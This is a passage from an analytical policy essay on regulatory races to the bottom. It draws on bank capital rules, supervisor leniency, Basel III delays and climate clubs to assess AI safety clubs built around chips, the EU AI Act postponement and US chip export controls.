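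These requirements applied to British banks and to the British subsidiaries of foreign banks, but not to foreign banks' branches. *Foreign investment, regulatory arbitrage, and the risk of US banking organizations* explains that, in general, a subsidiary is a separate company regulated by the host country, while a branch is regulated by its home country. Home regulators typically required 8 percent, while British requirements averaged 11 percent.

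*Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) followed 104 regulated banks and 173 foreign branches from 1998 to 2007. When a bank's capital requirement rose by a tenth, say from 10 to 11 percent, it cut its lending by about 7 percent. For every 1 percent that regulated banks cut their lending growth in response, foreign branches lending to the same industries raised theirs by 3 percent.

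Aiyar and colleagues calculate that the branches replaced about a third of the lost lending. There were more branches than regulated banks, but the average branch lent only £630 million a quarter, compared with £9.5 billion for the average regulated bank.

Total leakage was probably higher than the estimate, which leaves out loans from banks abroad and money that companies raised by selling bonds. Early results from related work also suggested that banking groups with both a subsidiary and a branch in Britain moved loans from the subsidiary to the branch, and that this shift was stronger than the one between unrelated banks. Such a group could avoid part of the requirement while still lending from Britain.

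Even so, two-thirds of the effect on lending remained. Governments can also narrow this gap by agreement, as they did when they extended Basel III's extra requirement to foreign banks.

### When arbitrage may be harmless

Evidence from bank takeovers is mixed. Karolyi and Taboada (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, examined 7,297 domestic and 916 cross-border deals announced between 1995 and 2012. In cross-border deals, the buyer's country tended to have stricter rules than the target's, as we would expect if banks were looking for lax regulators. But investors welcomed these deals, and the combined share-price gain for buyer and target was larger when the buyer came from a stricter country. Karolyi later concluded that "not all forms of regulatory arbitrage may be a cause for concern".

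A buyer from a strict country could well improve a badly run bank by bringing better controls. The purchase would then make the bank's business safer, even while moving business to a laxer regime. Rising share prices can't prove this, because shareholders also gain when a bank becomes so large that taxpayers will have to rescue it. The takeover study is a good reason not to treat every move towards lax rules as harmful, but a regulator would still need to look at what the buyer did with the bank afterwards.

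### One set of rules, two supervisors

American banking shows why governments may not be able to stop a race to the bottom just by adopting the same rules. Since the mid-1990s, federal and state supervisors have taken turns examining many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. Both apply the same rules and rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to compare how the two treated the same bank between 1996 and 2010. The schedule was fixed, so a bank couldn't choose the easier examiner for a bad year.

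Federal supervisors made 62 percent of the downgrades and state supervisors 38 percent. For downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, the federal share was 69 percent. State supervisors made 55 percent of the upgrades, which partly undid the federal decisions. The gap was widest in the score for a bank's management, probably because that score depends most on the examiner's judgement. Banks also held more capital, reported more bad loans and made lower profits under federal supervision.

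State supervisors objected to an early version of the study. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* quotes a critic who saw bias because two of the study's four economists worked in the Federal Reserve system. But the ratings are confidential, so outsiders couldn't have done the research on their own. Later papers, including *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026), build on the result.

It is harder to show that the federal supervisors were right. States with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures, and their banks were less likely to repay the government aid they received in the financial crisis. But state supervisors were especially lenient where unemployment was high, so weak local economies may partly explain both the failures and the lower repayment. Ratings of individual banks provide stronger evidence. The bigger the gap between a bank's state and federal ratings, the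 more likely the bank was to get into severe trouble later.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the leniency mainly to concern for the local economy and to shortages of staff and money. They found no support for the idea that examiners were corrupt or were hoping for jobs at the banks. Local economic concerns and shortages are causes within each state, so lenient enforcement need not mean that states were competing for banks.

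Banks could still exploit differences between supervisors. Their decisions about which states to enter were related to how lenient the supervisors were, and some banks switched supervisors. In 2007 the large mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal form, which moved it to the Office of Thrift Supervision. One of its existing regulators had started to look harder at its property appraisals, and another had criticised some of its loans. The same office supervised Washington Mutual, whose collapse in 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history. A congressional investigation blamed the failure largely on delays caused by inconsistent oversight.

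The two-bloc model shows why a government might enforce a shared rule weakly even if it signed the rule sincerely. Suppose both blocs agree on a safety level of 0.9, and A's inspectors let its developer slip to 0.8. A's payoff rises from 40.5 to 42.75 and B's falls to 37.75. If B does the same, each gets 40, only slightly less than under full enforcement. But if neither can see how the other enforces the rule, each has a reason to keep loosening enforcement until both are back at 0.4, with a payoff of 28.

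### When governments treat failure differently

A capital requirement also depends on what a government does when a bank fails. In 2003 the economist Viral Acharya asked whether countries should share one requirement if some rescue failing banks more readily than others.

In a hypothetical example, a bank lends 100, using 8 in equity and 92 in insured deposits. It can make a safe loan that returns 104, or a gamble with an 80% chance of returning 112 and a 20% chance of returning 60. The gamble returns less on average, but the owners don't bear the full loss if it fails. After repaying depositors, they expect 0.8 × 20 = 16 from the gamble and 12 from the safe loan, so gambling gains them 4. But they also risk losing the bank, whose future profits are worth 20 to them.

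If the government always closes failed banks, a gamble with a one-in-five chance of losing 20 has an expected cost to the owners of 4, just enough to deter them. If the government rescues half of the failed banks and lets their owners stay, the expected cost falls to 2, and the owners gamble. More equity would deter them because they would have more of their own money at stake.

| Government's policy and the value of future profits | Equity needed to deter gambling |
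|---|---|
| Always closes failed banks, profits worth 20 | 8 percent |
| Rescues half of them, profits worth 20 | 18 percent |
| Always closes failed banks, profits worth 15 | 13 percent |

A common requirement of 8 percent would therefore work in the first country but be too low in the second. Acharya also argues that banks that expect a rescue compete more aggressively, which reduces the profits of banks in the stricter country. If future profits there fall from 20 to 15, as in the last row, 8 percent is no longer enough in that country either. Its government may decide to rescue more banks so that they can compete, and both countries may end up with the more lenient policy. Uniform capital rules can thus shift the race to rescue policy, which the agreement doesn't cover.

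Supervision may suffer in a similar way. In a 2013 model by Florian Buck and Eva Schliephake, a regulator can keep banks sound by requiring more capital or by supervising them more closely. Closer supervision costs taxpayers money and is hard for other countries to observe. Without an agreement, countries undercut each other on capital, so a common requirement helps. But once the requirement is fixed, a government may put less effort into supervision, much as an AI developer may put less effort into safety work that isn't measured.

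### Waiting for each other over Basel III

The Basel agreements are the closest thing banking has to a worldwide rulebook, but each government has to write them into its own law. Aiyar and colleagues note that the designers of the 1988 minimum chose ratios that banks could meet without raising much new capital. Later versions required more, and the last part of Basel III, which regulators agreed in 2017, changes how banks calculate the riskiness of their assets. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States have all been slow to apply it, partly because they have been watching each other.

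The EU applied most of the rules from January 2025 but held back those on trading risk. In June 2025 the European Commission postponed these until January 2027, arguing that European banks needed a level playing field while other major financial centres had yet to act. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority had already moved its own starting date from 2026 to 2027, citing competitiveness, growth and uncertainty about American plans.

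In March 2026, three American agencies withdrew a 2023 bank capital proposal and issued new ones (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026). The Chinese financial news site 中财网 reported that the new plan would cut capital requirements by about 5 percent, whereas an earlier version might have raised them by 20 percent (*美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利*, 2026). The plan set no deadline (Bautzer and Wilkes, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, 2026). Banking and housing groups asked for a start no earlier than 2028 (Wolak, *Banking, housing finance groups urge Basel III capital rule changes*, 2026).

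In early December 2026, the Federal Reserve was preparing to finish the rules. Its vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, said this would give banks more certainty in planning, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

The British and European decisions are unusually clear evidence of regulatory competition, because officials openly linked their timing to what rivals were doing. Postponing the rules also leaves banks under a lower standard until they take effect. The American reasons were more domestic, and pressure from banks could explain the weaker proposal even without foreign competition. It is premature to call the whole episode a race to the bottom, because the EU applied most of the agreement before the United States, and regulators might reasonably conclude that the original version was too strict.

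### Lessons for testing AI systems

AI evaluations are more like the management score in a bank examination than a capital ratio, because an evaluator has to decide which dangers to test for, how hard to try to provoke them, and whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. Two countries could adopt identically worded rules and still reach very different decisions about the same system.

Governments could look for differences between evaluators by rotating them, as American bank supervisors do, but there are far fewer leading AI developers than banks. Switching from a state to a federal examiner changed a bank's rating by about a third of the rating's normal variation. By a rough calculation, detecting a gap of that size would take about 72 examinations by each type of evaluator, or 24 years if six developers were each examined once a year.

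Countries' AI evaluations should be easier to compare than their bank inspections, because two teams can test identical copies of a model, while two examiners can't easily inspect a bank independently at the same moment. A few joint tests might be enough to reveal that one country's evaluators repeatedly missed dangers that another's found. This would work only if developers gave both teams the same access, and it wouldn't show whether a government acted on what its evaluators found.

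Acharya's argument also applies to the enforcement of AI safety rules. A government may be unwilling to shut down its leading developer or make it pay for the harm it causes, much as some governments are unwilling to let a large bank fail. The developer then has less reason to be careful, so the same safety test gives less protection than it would in a country that enforced penalties. An agreement on testing would also have to cover what happens after a failed test.

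The British leakage estimate is a much less reliable guide to AI. Lenders to small firms need local knowledge, which limits how far foreign banks can replace domestic ones, whereas an AI developer can serve customers almost anywhere with the same model. Banks also fail often enough for researchers to compare lenient states with strict ones, so supervisors can learn from the failures. If lenient AI evaluators mainly raised the chance of a rare catastrophe, their records could look as good as those of strict evaluators for years.

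## Clubs that reward members for keeping a standard

Governments that have agreed on a common safety standard may still delay it, enforce it weakly or abandon it. They are more likely to keep it if they would lose something else they value by breaking it. The economist James Buchanan supplied much of the theory for such arrangements in 1965, when he described clubs as a way of paying for goods that are neither fully private nor fully public.

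### What a club can withhold

Members of a club share the cost of something they use together, and they keep out people who haven't paid. The Fraser Institute's *Clubs and Externalities* (2023) explains Buchanan's theory using the example of a swimming pool. Extra members reduce each person's share of the cost but make the pool more crowded. A bigger pool is less crowded but costs more, so the club has to choose the size of the pool and the number of members at the same time.

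In this invented example, an uncrowded pool is worth $400 a year to each member. A small pool costs $10,000 a year, and each member lowers its value to everyone by $1. A large pool costs $18,000 a year, and each member lowers its value to everyone by 45 cents. The table shows each member's gain after paying an equal share of the cost.

| | 100 members | 200 members |
|---|---|---|
| **Small pool** | $200 | $150 |
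| **Large pool** | $175 | $220 |

A club that will never have more than 100 members should build the small pool. If it can find 200, it should build the large one and stop recruiting there, because the crowding from another member would outweigh what the others saved in fees.

Buchanan also thought that group size affects whether people cooperate. According to Marciano's *James Buchanan* (2021), he expected people in a large group to treat everyone else's behaviour as fixed and leave others to contribute. In a small group, each person knows that the others will respond to what they do, so they may bargain or contribute willingly. This is mildly encouraging for AI, since only a few governments host the leading developers.

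Nobody can keep outsiders from benefiting from a lower risk of catastrophe, so it is a public good rather than a club good. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, compare it to a stable climate or the eradication of a disease. Each country can benefit from other countries' spending on safety without spending anything itself. They add that a powerful state may gain so much from a public good that it provides some of it alone. Governments in the two-bloc model do this when they require a safety level of 0.4 without any agreement, but a level of 0.9 would be best for both.

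A club for AI safety would therefore have to tie the public benefit to a separate one that members can withhold.

| Possible reward | Can the club withhold it? | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Yes, while few companies can make them | New members leave fewer chips for the others |
| Use of a model over the internet | Yes, at any time | Recipients may not want to depend on it |
| A copy of a model's weights | Only before sharing it | A country that leaves can keep it |
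| Access to members' markets | Yes | Members lose foreign products they want |
| Safety research | Only by keeping it secret | Outsiders' systems stay more dangerous |

A reward can be anything the club can refuse to outsiders. It doesn't have to be a private good like a chip, which two developers can't use at once. Safety research is a poor choice because, if harm crosses borders, a club that hides a way of preventing accidents will suffer some of the accidents outsiders could have prevented. The club would usually do better to give such research away, although Blomquist and colleagues warn that some safety work also makes AI more capable.

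The right size for the club also depends on the benefit. A full swimming club gains by turning people away, whereas an AI safety club needs to include every country with a dangerous developer. But members who want a larger share of scarce chips could have a selfish reason to keep a new country out.

### Who stays and who joins

Economists usually call a coalition stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In the two-bloc model, a bloc gains 6.25 by dropping from 0.9 to 0.4 while the other stays at 0.9, so without a club benefit the agreement is not stable. A bloc stays if leaving would also mean losing a benefit worth more than 6.25. The table shows the payoffs when membership gives each bloc a benefit of 10, provided that both join.

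| | Bloc B joins | Bloc B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Bloc A joins** | A gets 50.5, B gets 50.5 | A gets 21.75, B gets 46.75 |
| **Bloc A stays out** | A gets 46.75, B gets 21.75 | A gets 28, B gets 28 |

The club is stable once both blocs are in it, but it may never begin, because a bloc that expects the other to stay out should stay out too. The benefit has turned a prisoner's dilemma into a problem of trust. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) applies a stricter test of stability, which requires that no group of countries can gain by changing their decisions together. Two blocs outside the club fail this test, since both would gain 22.5 by joining at the same time. A conference where each bloc agrees to join if the other does could be enough to start the club.

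A club can offer a much smaller reward to keep members to a less demanding standard. In the two-bloc model, a government gains 25(s − 0.4)² by breaking a shared standard of s.

| Shared standard | Club benefit needed to prevent a breach | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 36% |
| 0.65 | 1.56 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 96% |
| 0.9 | 6.25 | 100% |

A club with little to offer should therefore begin with a modest standard. If the stakes rise, it needs to offer more. Doubling the prize for winning the race from 100 to 200 raises the benefit needed for a standard of 0.9 from 6.25 to 20.25. If the prize stays at 100 but each bloc loses an extra 25 when its rival wins, the benefit needed is 9.

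These figures assume that the club notices every breach. If inspectors catch only half, the benefit at stake has to be worth 12.5 to hold members to a standard of 0.9.

Members must also be willing to carry out the threat. Cutting off trade usually hurts both sides, so a country might expect the others to relent. In a race, though, withholding chips can help the country that does it. If losing access to chips lowers B's chance of winning by 7 percentage points, A's chance rises by 7, so A would gladly carry out the threat. But A would also gain by withholding chips from a B that had kept every rule. B therefore has little reason to accept a burdensome standard unless A would lose something by breaking the bargain.

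### Climate agreements with and without penalties

Climate policy also combines private costs with shared benefits, and economists have studied climate clubs in much more detail. In Nordhaus's simplest model, a country acting alone sets a carbon price equal to the damage that a tonne of carbon dioxide does to its own people. If the world consisted of ten equal countries, each would charge a tenth of the best price.

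Countries could agree to charge more for emissions, but large agreements tend to collapse. Suppose each of ten identical countries gains 1 from every unit of emissions that any country cuts, and that cutting x units costs a country x²/2. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit. Members of a coalition count the benefits to one another, so in a coalition of four, each cuts 4. If one leaves, the other three cut only 3 each.

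| Countries in the coalition | Payoff to a member that stays | Payoff to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

Nobody would leave a coalition of two, and a member of a coalition of three is indifferent between staying and leaving. In any larger coalition, a member gains by leaving, because it saves the cost of its own emissions cuts and still benefits from most of the others' cuts. Agreements that everyone will keep are therefore either small or change very little, which Nordhaus calls the small coalition paradox.

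Having only two AI blocs would make a standard easier to maintain, because each could respond to the other's open breach by lowering its own standard. Penalties matter more when there are several blocs.

Nordhaus's remedy is a climate club whose members charge at least an agreed carbon price at home and put a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. In one example, the agreed price is $25 a tonne, and the United States is deciding what to do after all other rich countries have joined. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

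| Tariff on non-members | US joins | US stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4 percent | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Without a tariff, joining the club would cost the United States $11.6 billion more in emissions cuts and save it only $3.4 billion more in climate damage. The tariff makes joining worthwhile because members collect it from outsiders and avoid paying it themselves. Modest tariffs usually benefit the country that charges them, so members have no reason to back down from imposing them.

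Nordhaus then simulated the choices of 15 countries and regions. None joined without a tariff. At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of 2 percent brought in all of them. At $50, a tariff of 5 percent secured more than 90 percent of the possible gain. At $100, most stayed out and paid the tariff, and with medium tariffs the world's average carbon price was lower than with a $50 target. This happened because, as in the two-bloc model, a stricter standard makes cheating more profitable but doesn't increase the penalty.

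The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had no such penalties. When he started simulations with the countries that had accepted binding limits under it, the coalition collapsed every time.

These results assume that outsiders never retaliate against the tariff. Nordhaus proposes changing trade law to forbid retaliation, and warns that a climate club could endanger an open trading system that took decades to build. The simulations also leave out sudden catastrophes. If damage became unlimited above some level of emissions, Nordhaus expects that several different groups of countries could keep the world below that level, and that an agreement might survive one country leaving but not several joining and leaving. AI may have such thresholds too, in which case a club that works well against ordinary accidents could be much less dependable against the worst ones.

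*Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) relaxes the earlier assumption about retaliation, using a much more detailed model of world trade in which outsiders can respond with their own tariffs. It compares a club with a carbon border tax, a more popular idea that charges imports for the emissions from making them.

Even the best possible border taxes achieve only 3.4 percent of what ideal carbon pricing everywhere would. Many emissions come from goods that countries never trade. The tax on an import also depends on the average emissions of its industry in the exporting country, so a foreign factory can't lower its bill by becoming cleaner. When taxed countries use less energy, the price of energy falls and other countries use more.

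A club does far better because it presses governments to tax all their emissions at home. In this model, the founders set the highest carbon price at which every country will still join, so no member has to impose the penalty.

| Founding members | Carbon price per tonne | Cut in world emissions | Share of the ideal cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and US | $53 | 18.6% | about 45% |
| EU, US and China | $89 | 28.0% | 68% |

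If the EU is the only founder, the share is 33 percent. China's membership makes so much difference because being shut out of three huge markets is far worse than being shut out of two.

A tariff on AI services from countries with lax rules would share two of the border tax's faults. A careful developer would pay as much as a careless one from the same country, and the tariff would not cover systems that developers use only internally. The host-country rules described earlier avoid the first fault because they apply to each product separately, but they don't cover internal systems either. A club could cover them by making access to chips or trade depend on how a government regulates all AI development in its territory.

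### Easier terms for some countries

Iverson (2024), in *Tiered Climate Clubs*, argues that if a climate club stays small, outsiders are more likely to retaliate, members make expensive emissions cuts while cheaper ones elsewhere go unused, and industry moves to non-member countries. Iverson proposes a club with two tiers instead. A few large economies set their own carbon price, and every other country must charge a fixed fraction of that price or face tariffs.

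This works like matched giving to charity. If the fraction is 43 percent, a $10 rise in the first tier's price raises the price everywhere else by $4.30, so the first tier gets more for its money and chooses a higher price. In Iverson's main simulation, where the United States and the EU form the first tier, the world achieves 32 percent of the ideal emissions cut, compared with 7 percent when every country acts alone and 9 percent when the United States and the EU form an ordinary club. That comparison assumes the ordinary club attracts no new members, but in Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's model the same two founders attract every other country. Two tiers are probably most useful when the founders' threats are too weak to bring others in on equal terms.

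Easier terms are more of a problem in an AI race, because the country that gets them also gets a better chance of winning. Suppose bloc A chooses its own safety level and B has to match 80 percent of it. A then chooses 0.93 and B has to keep 0.74. A gets 35.2 and B gets 44.5, both more than the 28 each would get by competing. B would gain only 2.9 by breaking the rule, so it takes a smaller penalty to keep B in than it would in a club of equals.

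But if B has to match less than about 60 percent, A would rather stay at 0.4 than be careful and lose the prize to B. The 43 percent in Iverson's simulation would be too low to work here. So a lower tier would suit countries that use AI or build modest systems, but not a close rival.

Iverson expects critics to call the idea "neocolonial bullying", since rich countries would be forcing poorer ones to help with a problem that the rich mostly caused. Iverson replies that no agreement will work without some coercion, and that the second tier gains the most from this one. B also gains more than A in the example above. These gains answer the complaint that the burden on poorer countries is unfair, but not the complaint that rich countries would be deciding for them.

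### Proposals for an AI club

Several proposals would build an AI club around computer chips. The best known is *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024). Members would regulate their most advanced AI systems to prevent catastrophes, share the benefits of safe ones, and stop non-members from undercutting them. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from advanced chips and models. The United States and its democratic allies could make this threat because they contributed more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain.

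*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that an international agency certify each country's rules for advanced AI, and that countries without a certificate be barred from importing the best chips. Chips should be easier to withhold than the nuclear equipment that governments already control. At many steps in chip production, only one to three companies in the world can do the work, while each item of that nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

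Both plans pass the test for members as long as a country would lose more than it gained by leaving. Belfield concedes that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made large stocks of advanced chips less necessary. O'Keefe points to China's efforts to build its own chip industry. A threat strong enough today might therefore be too weak in a few years, just when the race is closest and cheating is most tempting.

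A club that relies on access to chips has particular trouble disciplining the country that supplies them. O'Keefe worries that governments will be lenient with their own leading companies for national security reasons. If the United States did this, the other members could hardly punish it by withholding American chips, so they would need to threaten to cut off something else, such as access to their markets or to the Dutch machines that chip factories depend on. Iverson cites research on the Paris climate agreement that suggests the United States may be "too big to punish". In Iverson's simulations, the club achieves only half as much when first-tier members can't discipline each other.

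Sharing benefits could attract countries that have few chips and no leading developer. O'Keefe suggests letting them choose between cheap access to models, computing power, help adapting AI to local needs, and cash. He also warns that a country might leave and keep what it had received. Continuous rewards, such as access to a model on members' own servers, are best for preventing this, because a country that leaves stops receiving them.

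Dividing the benefits can also make a club unstable. In an example from Nordhaus, three countries have 300 to share and decide by majority vote. An equal split gives each 100, but two countries can vote for 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of them a better deal, so no division lasts. Nordhaus avoids the problem by leaving out payments between members, though he suggests gentler obligations for very poor countries. An AI club that has to pay countries to join could instead write the shares into its founding treaty and make them hard to change.

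In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a broader coalition in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Member democracies would share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate safety rules, help defend each other and reject the use of AI for repression. They would try to make joining as attractive as possible and staying out a disadvantage. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies, then admit other countries prepared to meet its standards, and ideally include the whole world.

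Unlike the other two, this plan asks for much more than safety. A government that would accept strict testing but not the political conditions gets no chips whether or not it tests, so the threat of exclusion gives it no reason to test. The more conditions a club adds, the fewer countries it can influence on any one of them. Amodei would presumably answer that a repressive state with advanced AI is one of the dangers. That supports keeping such a state weak, which is a different aim from getting it to be careful.

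### The countries left outside

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) objects that the dangers Amodei describes, such as engineered viruses, don't stop at the coalition's borders. Ryan argues that a closed group can't inspect the places where many of the risks are, and that countries with no part in writing the rules won't readily accept them. He prefers the example of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspections cover rivals as well as friends.

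The two-bloc model partly supports this objection. Suppose A shuts B out permanently, and losing the chips lowers B's chance of winning by 7 percentage points. B has nothing more to lose, so both blocs require only 0.4. A gets 35 and B gets 21, and B's system still does 9 of harm to A's people. If both had joined a club with a standard of 0.9, each would have got 40.5, and B's system would have done only 0.25 of harm to A.

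But A isn't always better off letting B in. If exclusion would set B back by more than 12.5 percentage points, A gets more than 40.5 by keeping B out, even though this makes the world more dangerous. Whoever controls the chips may therefore prefer a large lead to a safe club, and may call the policy a safety measure either way. An outsider has good reason to ask which conditions would end its exclusion.

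Exclusion could also make a rival more hostile. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) describes Amodei's essay as tying technical standards to ideology and fitting American strategy against China. A government that sees the club this way is more likely to invest in its own chips than to apply for membership. In Stafford and colleagues' model, greater hostility can lead a country that has fallen behind to gamble.

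Besides doubting a club's motives, outsiders may doubt that its rewards will last. On June 12, 2026, the day after Amodei published the essay, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't easily separate users by country, so it disabled the models for everyone. According to the Fudan article, the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. A country that had accepted a demanding standard in return for access to those models would have lost that access without breaking any rule.

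Supporters of a club can reply that a worldwide agreement would take too long. Ryan himself recalls that in 2001 the United States abandoned a decade of work on inspections for biological weapons, and Belfield notes that the nuclear system took decades to build. A small group could start sooner. Its members might be protected even from countries that never join, because a country without advanced chips may be unable to build the most dangerous systems. Outsiders can benefit too. In Nordhaus's simulations with a modest carbon price and low tariffs, even countries that stay out prefer the club to no agreement, because they gain more from the members' emissions cuts than they lose from the tariffs.

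That reply is convincing for countries far from building dangerous AI. It is much weaker for China, the rival whose restraint matters most to the United States and whose membership does most to strengthen the climate club. O'Keefe leaves open whether a club should admit only democracies and notes that China has shown some interest in preventing a catastrophe. If the club's main purpose is safety, it should offer China chips in return for safeguards that inspectors can check, and publish the terms before China can manage without the chips.

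## Whether AI rules are racing to the bottom

No safety club of this kind exists yet, so each government sets its own AI rules while watching the others. Carruthers and Lamoreaux test for a regulatory race by asking whether firms move in response to rules, and whether governments shape their rules to influence those moves. For AI, the evidence about governments is much better than the evidence about firms, because governments publish their reasons, while developers rarely have to explain where they build or why they hold back a product.

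### Whether developers move or hold back products

No study appears to have counted how many AI developers have moved abroad to escape a safety rule. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, writing before the changes of 2026, suggest that companies may respond to light American regulation by shifting their operations to the United States. This prediction would be hard to test, because a company that expands in America may simply want chips, investors or staff.

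There is a little more evidence about withheld products. Lancieri and colleagues report that Meta and Apple delayed their latest AI models in Europe or avoided launching them there, citing legal uncertainty, but they don't measure how many launches were late or by how long. The strictest duties in the EU's AI Act can't have been the immediate obstacle, because they still haven't taken effect. The companies may have worried about those future duties, or about European privacy or competition law. Some delay may be desirable if a company uses the time to test its model.

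According to Chatham House, a London policy institute, most major AI companies have agreed to follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which covers transparency, safety and security. The code isn't binding, so signing it commits them to little. But their signing suggests that developers would rather accept some European oversight than lose European customers.

Threats to leave are even harder to study. Lancieri and colleagues mention that many people have suggested Apple or Meta could quit the EU, but that is not the same as either company threatening to. Anthropic's 2025 warning that developers might have to move overseas was about electricity, not safety rules. Nobody seems to have counted such threats, or the rules that officials weakened because of them, and a private threat may leave no record.

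The clearest case of regulatory arbitrage is Chinese developers' use of overseas data centres. American export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese labs could rent the same chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to prevent this. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. The Business Times, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), cited unnamed sources who said that the Chinese lab Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to chips overseas.

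This episode shows that developers can move their computing abroad without moving their staff or headquarters. It doesn't show that they would do so to avoid safety tests, because export controls are meant to slow a rival. Developers could avoid a country's strict training rules in the same way, and only a government with power over the chips could use the same remedy to stop them.

An American rule on how developers train and test their models wouldn't cover a model that a lab trained in China and an American company runs on its own servers. The Republican chairs of two House committees reported in November 2026 that Airbnb, DoorDash and others had adopted Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The companies like these models because they are cheap, work well and are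 easy to customise, so this isn't regulatory arbitrage. The chairs recommend barring such models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and warn that removing them later would take years. Rules for the companies that use AI could reach these models more easily than rules for developers, although those companies may be unable to find a dangerous fault that the developer left in.

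### How Europe postponed its AI Act

The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but its duties take effect in stages. The heaviest apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU law, proposed postponing and softening some of these duties. The European Parliament approved an amended version of the proposal on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, as Agence Europe reported in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

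| Duty | Original Act | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | From August 2026 | Once standards are ready, by December 2027 at the latest | From December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products | From August 2027 | Once standards are ready, by August 2028 at the latest | From August 2028 |
| Staff understanding of AI | Companies must ensure it | Governments promote it instead | Companies must support it, but needn't guarantee any level |
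| Registering systems that a company judges not to be high-risk | Required | Not required | Required, with less information |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | From August 2026 | Six months later | Four months later |
| Making sexual images of real people without consent | No specific ban | No specific ban | Banned from December 2026 |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) gives practical reasons for the delay. The technical standards that help companies comply were late, and the national authorities responsible for enforcement were set up late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Lawmakers maintained that they were not reducing the protection the Act was meant to achieve.

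The 16-month delay leaves people without the protection these duties would provide, and some of its effects will last longer. If a company lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin, it can keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. The delay therefore gives companies more time to put systems on the market that may stay exempt for years.

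Critics disagree about how much changed. Armangau (2025) reported in *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* that experts and members of the European Parliament regretted the retreat. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the original Act excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because the EU had only gained time.

Competition with other economies was part of the background. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, cites Mario Draghi's report on Europe's economy, which warned that excessive regulation could make EU companies less competitive "compared to other blocs". When governments gave the law their final approval, the Cypriot minister Marilena Raouna called it a step towards "a more competitive European Union", in a statement published as the EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*.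 But the reasons given in the law itself don't mention any foreign AI rule or any developer that might leave. The law is therefore weaker evidence of regulatory competition than the delay to Basel III, which the Commission justified by pointing to other financial centres that had yet to act.

The savings also look too small to affect where companies build advanced AI. Niestadt reports that the Commission estimated its proposal would save businesses up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, with more than half coming from the change to staff training. Chatham House cites industry estimates that the largest cloud companies will spend $527 billion on capital investment in 2026. The Commission didn't carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical, so it estimated the savings but not the harm that a delay might allow.

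The delay to high-risk duties doesn't apply to the Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models, which matter most in a race to build advanced AI. According to Chatham House, France and Germany had earlier lobbied successfully to weaken those duties, citing concerns about competitiveness. As with child labour in the American North, competition seems to have kept the rules from becoming strict in the first place.

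EU countries may also compete with each other under the shared Act. Each has to set up a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test AI systems under a regulator's supervision before selling them. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, says countries are moving early partly to attract AI businesses, and warns that companies could engage in "sandbox arbitrage" if national regulators interpret the Act differently. Nobody has measured whether this happens, and the 2026 law gives countries until August 2027 to set up their sandboxes. Companies can't use a sandbox to escape the Act's rules, so countries may compete mainly by offering better help, which would be harmless.

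The 2026 law also reduces the scope for this kind of competition. It makes the EU's central AI Office the only supervisor of many AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, so those companies have fewer national regulators to choose between.

### Washington against the states

The US federal government has been trying to override state AI laws. A provision in a 2025 budget bill would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, but it failed, as did another attempt that November. DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) notes that both parties criticised such proposals and that some governors objected.

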